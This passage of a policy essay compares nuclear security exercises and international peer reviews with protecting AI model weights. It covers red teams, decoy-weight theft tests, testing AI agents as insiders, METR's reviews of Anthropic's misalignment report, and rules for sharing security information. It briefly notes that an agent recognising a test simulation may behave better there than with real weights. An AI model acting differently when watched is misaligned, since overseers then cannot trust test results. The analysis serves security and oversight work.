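In a force-on-force exercise, a mock attack team tries to reach a target inside a nuclear site while the guards try to stop it. American law has required such exercises at nuclear power plants at least every three years since 2005. The planners study the site and choose attacks that fall within its design basis threat. Both sides carry weapons that fire laser beams instead of bullets, and sensors on their clothing register hits. Controllers follow both teams to keep everyone safe and to decide, for example, whether a simulated explosive would have opened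 a door. Other guards protect the site during the exercise.

Much depends on timing. The guards have a chance to stop a theft if:

response time < time the attackers still need after the first alarm

If the attackers need eight more minutes and the guards arrive in five, the guards can intercept them. If the exercise reveals a route that takes only four minutes, the operator can move the sensors outwards, add a barrier or station guards closer. It may have to post extra guards until the permanent fix is in place, and it can test that fix in a later exercise.

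An exercise is useful only if the defenders do not know too much about it in advance. Before a 2003 test at Y-12, the American plant that stores much of the country's highly enriched uranium, two guards saw computer simulations of the planned attacks. The Department of Energy's inspector general later judged the test results unreliable.

Simpler tests can also correct misplaced confidence. Bunn and Sagan describe a company that was sure its portal monitor could detect a particular radioactive sample. The company gave the sample to a security expert, who carried it through undetected three times out of five. In another study, researchers defeated all 120 types of seal they tested without being detected by the usual inspection.

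### Hired attack teams at AI companies

The AI counterpart is a red team, a group that a developer hires to attack its own systems. RAND recommends outside teams that can realistically imitate the attackers a developer expects. The developer can have the team try to steal a decoy file of random numbers, as large as the weights and protected by the same controls, so that a successful theft doesn't create a stolen copy of the real weights.

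The timing rule still applies. At an outbound limit of 100 gigabytes a day, a 1-terabyte decoy takes ten days to copy out. If the first alarm comes after two days, staff have eight days left to cut the connection. If they take nine, the developer has to lower the limit, improve the alarm or let staff act sooner.

Red teams at an AI developer have some advantages over the mock attackers in nuclear security exercises. They can attack the systems the developer actually uses, with the tools a criminal would use, and repeat the attack the day after the developer fixes a flaw. They can also surprise almost everyone at the developer, whereas a nuclear site has to announce an exercise in advance so that armed guards do not mistake it for a real attack.

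A red team can imitate a criminal gang much better than it can imitate a state. Ten specialists working for a few months roughly match the attackers in RAND's third class, but no developer can hire the equivalent of the fifth. A hired team also cannot threaten an employee's children or break into a supplier that has not agreed to the test. Even for weaker attackers, passing several tests is limited evidence of security. A company that stops only half of real attacks still has a one in eight chance of passing three independent tests.

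Tests should include insiders, because an outside team may spend weeks getting the access an employee has on the first day. Bunn and Sagan want nuclear red teams to look for ways several insiders could steal material together. A developer can similarly give testers ordinary staff accounts and see whether colleagues approve a plausible but improper request. It should tell staff that such tests happen and use failures to improve the process, since punishing mistakes would discourage staff from reporting real ones.

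Developers also need to test AI agents as insiders. A developer can place an agent in a simulated company, give it a chance to copy decoy weights or approve its own request, and repeat the test thousands of times, which no nuclear site could do with an employee. However, an agent that recognises the simulation may behave better there than it would with the real weights, so the developer still has to limit what the agent can access.

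## Peer review and exchange of good practice

An operator that tests its own defences learns only about its own site. Nuclear operators and states also learn from one another, through visiting experts, training centres and shared accounts of what works. But a description of a weakness that is clear enough to help another operator may also help a thief.

### An IPPAS mission from invitation to follow-up

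The IAEA started the International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) in 1995, after a series of smuggling cases. A state invites a team of foreign experts to review how it protects nuclear material. According to the IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS)*, 60 countries had hosted 100 missions by September 2023. At least five more missions followed in 2024, and the IAEA's *Strengthening Global Nuclear Security Through IPPAS Missions* (2025) reports more than 60 host countries.

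The state formally requests a mission and chooses what the team will review. The options are its national laws and regulator, particular facilities, transport, radioactive sources such as those in hospitals, and computer security. The IAEA then proposes a team, usually of five to nine people, for the host to confirm. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a British inspector led a mission to Bangladesh with experts from Australia, the Czech Republic, France, the Netherlands, Russia and the United States.

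Before the team arrives, the host compiles its laws, regulations and site descriptions. Bayer is an Australian official who has served on, led and hosted missions. In *IPPAS Missions*, he recalls that Australia had never compiled such a full account before its first mission in 2013, so its officials learned a good deal from the preparation alone.

The visit lasts two weeks. The team spends the first four or five days on presentations, interviews and site visits, and the rest writing. Members reach their conclusions by consensus and sort them into recommendations, suggestions and good practices. The host often has only 12 to 24 hours to comment on the first draft. It receives the confidential final report about two months after the visit.

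Three to five years later, the host may invite a team back to check its progress. When Australia did so in 2017, it had dealt with some of the recommendations, was still working on others and had declined the rest.

Many members of a mission team are inspectors at home, but Bayer says that on a mission they should take what the host tells them at face value. The host also chooses the sites, so a government that wanted to hide a badly guarded store could leave it off the list.

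### What outsiders learn

The IAEA treats the report as highly confidential, and the host decides whether anyone else may read it. *International Nuclear Security Peer Reviews* (Nilsson, Bernhard and Jorant, 2016) objects that the press release after a mission usually contains no findings, so outsiders learn nothing about how good the host's security is. But it notes that the Netherlands, Hungary and Canada had published the results on their national rules. Australia published its report after removing sensitive details. A state can publish findings about its national rules fairly safely because much of its nuclear law is already public, unlike the alarm layout at a particular site.

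The IAEA also keeps a database of more than 500 good practices that its teams have seen. It adds an entry only with the host's permission, and only officials designated by each country can read the database. In 2023 the agency published 100 entries without naming the countries. One site promptly disables the badges of staff who are on sick leave or long business trips. At another, guards accompany operating staff on their rounds to learn what the plant normally looks like. A thief would learn little from the published entries because they describe what unnamed sites do well.

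### Operators reviewing one another

Nuclear power companies have reviewed each other's safety since 1989, when they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in response to the Chernobyl accident. Almost all of them belong, including American, Russian and Chinese operators. Engineers from other companies visit a plant, watch its staff at work and give the managers a confidential report. Members also report mishaps to WANO so that others can avoid them.

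Nuclear plant operators can be frank with each other because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. They also risk little commercially, since a plant in Ohio does not compete for customers with one in Guangdong.

Peer reviews can also miss a lot. Tokyo Electric Power was a WANO member when three of its Fukushima reactors melted down in 2011. WANO then widened its reviews to cover emergency preparedness and some aspects of plant design, and members agreed to more frequent visits.

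WANO's closest counterpart in security is the World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS), founded in Vienna in 2008. It publishes guides to good practice, runs workshops and certifies security managers, but it does not run regular plant reviews comparable to WANO's. Nilsson and colleagues urged operators to exchange experience on security as they already do on safety.

One reason they have been slower to do so is that publishing a security weakness, such as a gap in a fence, may invite a break-in, whereas publishing a safety weakness doesn't make an accident more likely. Lithuania's nuclear regulator, VATESI, put the report of an IAEA safety review online soon after the team's visit in May 2026. Rival states also take part in safety reviews more openly. Nuclear Engineering International reported that a 24-member team that reviewed China's safety regulation included American and Russian experts.

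### The summits and the centre near Beijing

President Barack Obama launched the Nuclear Security Summits in 2010 to get national leaders to deal with what had been a technical subject. Leaders and delegates from around 50 countries met in Washington, Seoul, The Hague and again in Washington in 2016. Each country made its own promises, known as "house gifts", or joined others in a group promise, a "gift basket", instead of negotiating a treaty. Countries reported at the next summit on what they had done.

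Tobey (2016) explains in *Descending From the Summit* that this worked without a binding agreement because governments' interests were "coincident, not competitive". A state that improves its own vaults is safer even if no other state does the same, whereas cutting its arsenal alone may make it weaker.

In *The Nuclear Security Summits*, Holgate counts 935 national commitments and institutional achievements. Holgate led the American preparations and so has an interest in the summits' reputation, but many of the results are easy to check. According to Neakrase, 15 countries gave up their civilian stocks of weapons-usable material. The Obama administration counted more than 20 countries that held or invited peer reviews.

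It is harder to say how much of this the summits caused. Tobey notes that many of the projects were already under way and needed only final approval, which leaders had a reason to give before going to Washington. The summits also did not speed up every kind of project. Nine research reactors switched away from highly enriched uranium between 2009 and 2014, down from 18 in the previous five years, although more reactors closed. Since 2016, only two countries have given up their weapons-usable material. Fading attention probably explains part of that decline, but the countries that found it easiest to give up their material had already done so.

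The summits had gaps even at their peak. Russia, the largest holder of fissile material, boycotted the last one. About 83 percent of the world's stock was in military programmes, which most of the agreements did not cover.

Another result was a training centre in a science park 35 kilometres from Tiananmen Square. The United States and China agreed in January 2011 to build it, and it opened in 2016. A Chinese state agency runs it and trains staff from across the Asia-Pacific region in testing equipment, detecting intruders, responding to attacks and stopping smugglers. Thorpe, a fellow at NTI, thinks the two governments would find it exceedingly difficult to build such a centre together today. But the centre has stayed open as relations have worsened, and the unofficial Chinese-American dialogue on nuclear security met there in July 2026. It has probably lasted partly because it teaches general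 skills on training equipment, so neither country has to show the other how it guards its own plutonium.

### The evidence that reviews work

Finland has hosted three IPPAS missions and says it is using the latest findings to rewrite its nuclear law. Most evidence of what these missions achieve comes from hosts' own accounts, often in IAEA publications, and secrecy makes better evidence hard to get. Outsiders cannot compare how many recommendations different states carry out. Bayer warns that even the number of recommendations a state receives means little, because it depends on how many sites the team visited and how open the host was.

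Coverage is easier to measure. IPPAS teams had completed 74 missions by October 2016 and 100 by September 2023, so they added just under four a year. Nilsson and colleagues wanted about 20 a year, half of them in countries with nuclear programmes, of which they counted at least 56. At four missions a year, each of those countries would get a visit about once every 14 years, even if no mission went anywhere else. According to the IAEA, 60 of the first 100 missions went to Europe and only two to North America. Nilsson and colleagues also thought there were nowhere near enough qualified experts for a much larger programme.

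Voluntary reporting has similar gaps. Environment Africa Magazine (2026) reports that only 34 of the 145 states in the IAEA's incident database reported anything in 2025. Some of the others may have had nothing to report. But the number of reported incidents rose from 147 to 236 in a year because states were reporting old ones, so a low count for one year may leave out incidents that states report later.

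Political attention has faded too. Neakrase reports that a group of senior officials set up to continue the summits' work became dormant during the pandemic. In 2024, ministers at the IAEA's security conference failed for the first time to agree on a declaration. The Stimson Center's *Nuclear Security News and Member Updates Roundup, May and June 2026* (2026) describes a half-year in which drones struck nuclear facilities in Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. Technical exchange continues, but fewer leaders are asking their officials for results.

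### What exists for AI in 2026

AI has parts of this system. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum also works with outsiders. In 2025 it helped arrange consultations on which Lackner and Kara partly based their report on nuclear security. They recommend permanent contacts between AI developers and nuclear security experts.

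The SL5 Task Force is closer to the bodies that write nuclear guidance. Its draft describes what a very secure AI facility would need, without saying where any existing company falls short. In 2024, security agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand also published joint guidance on running AI systems securely, including how to isolate stored weights.

Government testing institutes, such as Britain's AISI and America's CAISI, do more detailed work. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could combine to take control of a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day, and disclosed them publicly only afterwards. Developers can often fix a flaw before disclosing it, because software is quicker to repair than a physical barrier.

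None of these bodies is known to send teams of foreign experts to review how a developer protects its weights. A developer can dispute even a careful review if the reviewers lacked inside access, as Anthropic did when reviewers reportedly put its security at or just below SL3.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work is the nearest thing to an IPPAS mission at an AI company, although it has focused on whether models misbehave and how much they speed up research, rather than on theft. METR began with a trial, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it assess the risks from AI agents working inside their companies. METR could see evidence from all four competitors, and none of them had to show it to the others.

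In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

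The public learns more from this than from an IPPAS press release. Readers did not get the examples, which might have helped someone evade the monitoring, but they learned that the public version made the monitoring look stronger than it was. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but did neither. However, the reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight, and they could not check the internal report against the company's systems.

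On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it would give METR much more access. Six METR staff would be able to use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, and Anthropic would have no veto over their published risk analysis. Japanese press coverage of the change included *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

More access also gave METR more evidence that it could not publish. Anthropic said it cut parts of METR's November assessment to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could at least say what kinds of evidence were missing and whether its conclusions depended on that evidence. A nuclear host keeps its report secret mainly from thieves, but an AI company also has to keep such a report from competitors.

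*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but Anthropic can remove its evaluators, while a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

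The claim that METR is too close to be useful is weaker, given how critical the October review was. METR may also have had some influence. In May, after reviewing an earlier report, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. But METR has no power over Anthropic, just as an IPPAS team has none over its host, and nobody treats an IPPAS visit as a substitute for a national regulator.

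### The dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers also depend on what employees are allowed to tell them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

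The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public evidence does not show who is right. On either account, staff and managers disagreed about what an employee could properly tell an outside evaluator, or how. An IPPAS host reduces the risk of such disagreements by agreeing the scope with the IAEA in advance and appointing one official to coordinate what the team receives. An AI company could do the same in writing, and add a protected way for employees to contact the reviewer when they think managers are withholding information.

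### What can be shared safely

Nuclear reviewers mostly come from regulators and operators that do not compete with the host. An engineer from one AI developer who reviewed another would learn how a competitor's systems work, and would probably still remember this after returning to work. Exchanges between competitors also raise antitrust concerns. American antitrust authorities said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to break the law. Companies would take a bigger legal risk if they used the same meetings to agree on when to release their models.

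The most serious danger is that a spy might get hold of the findings. A thief who learns about a hole in a plutonium store's fence still has to go there, but one who learns about a flaw in a developer's network may be able to use it from abroad the same day. The danger grows with the number of recipients. If each of n companies has a 2 percent chance of letting an unfixed flaw leak, and the chances are independent, then:

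chance of a leak = 1 − 0.98^n

If a developer tells other companies about a security flaw, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 percent with five companies and 64 percent with 50. Keeping the flaw secret is also risky, because developers often use the same chips, cloud services and software, so others may have the same flaw. The developer should therefore warn those who are probably exposed and tell everyone else after the repair.

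How much the parties can share depends on the subject and on who they are:

| Subject | Companies in one country | Allied governments | Rival governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| General standards, such as two-person approval | Publish | Publish | Publish |
| Incident categories, such as "stolen administrator account" | Share promptly | Share promptly | Share without names, after a delay |
| Test methods, such as an attack on decoy weights | Share most of them | Share most of them | Share basic ones |
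| Details of a particular defence | Show to a neutral reviewer | Share case by case | Withhold |
| Unfixed flaws | Warn those exposed | Warn those exposed | Withhold, except in an emergency |

Test methods are the hardest information to classify as safe or unsafe to share. Sharing a method for checking whether staff approve improper requests reveals little, since any competent intruder would try making such requests anyway. But a test designed around an unusual alarm may reveal how the alarm works. A developer could share the purpose of such a test without the details.

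### Reviews among companies, allies and rivals

Companies in one country could start with a neutral reviewer, as the four developers did with METR. The reviewer could give each company its findings privately, then publish common weaknesses without saying who had them. This anonymity would protect companies less than it protects countries that host IAEA reviews, because the IAEA can hide one country among more than 60, while competitors could often guess which of four developers a finding described. To make this harder, the reviewer would have to combine findings from several years or include more companies.

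Allied governments can go further by exchanging experts who hold security clearances and have a legal duty of secrecy. British experts could visit an American developer's data centre, and American experts a British one. Ding found that sharing complex technology depends on trust between experts, which is a reason to send the same people repeatedly. Bayer likewise valued having two members of Australia's first team return for the follow-up, although newcomers noticed other things. Allied reviewers would still need the company's consent or a law requiring it to admit them.

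Rivals have reviewed nuclear security together, but under conditions that are hard to reproduce for AI. Both the United States and China have hosted IPPAS missions. The IAEA (2024) reports that a nine-person team spent nearly two weeks in the United States that year. In Bangladesh, Russian and American experts served on the same team, and neither country needed Bangladesh's nuclear material. But a Chinese expert inside an American AI data centre would see defences that Chinese intelligence might want to defeat.

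Washington and Beijing could avoid that problem by reviewing each other's rules rather than each other's data centres. Nilsson and colleagues recommended that a larger IPPAS also emphasise national rules, because these are seldom secret. American and Chinese experts could examine who sets the security standards for developers, who checks that they are met, and how a company reports a theft. Such a review would not show whether any particular company was well protected.

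The two governments could also copy the centre near Beijing by sending instructors to a shared site with ordinary servers and a decoy weight file. Trainees from both countries and elsewhere could practise noticing an unusual transfer and cutting the connection. Neither side would need to bring its own security system, and anything the other side's spies learned there would already be in published guidance.
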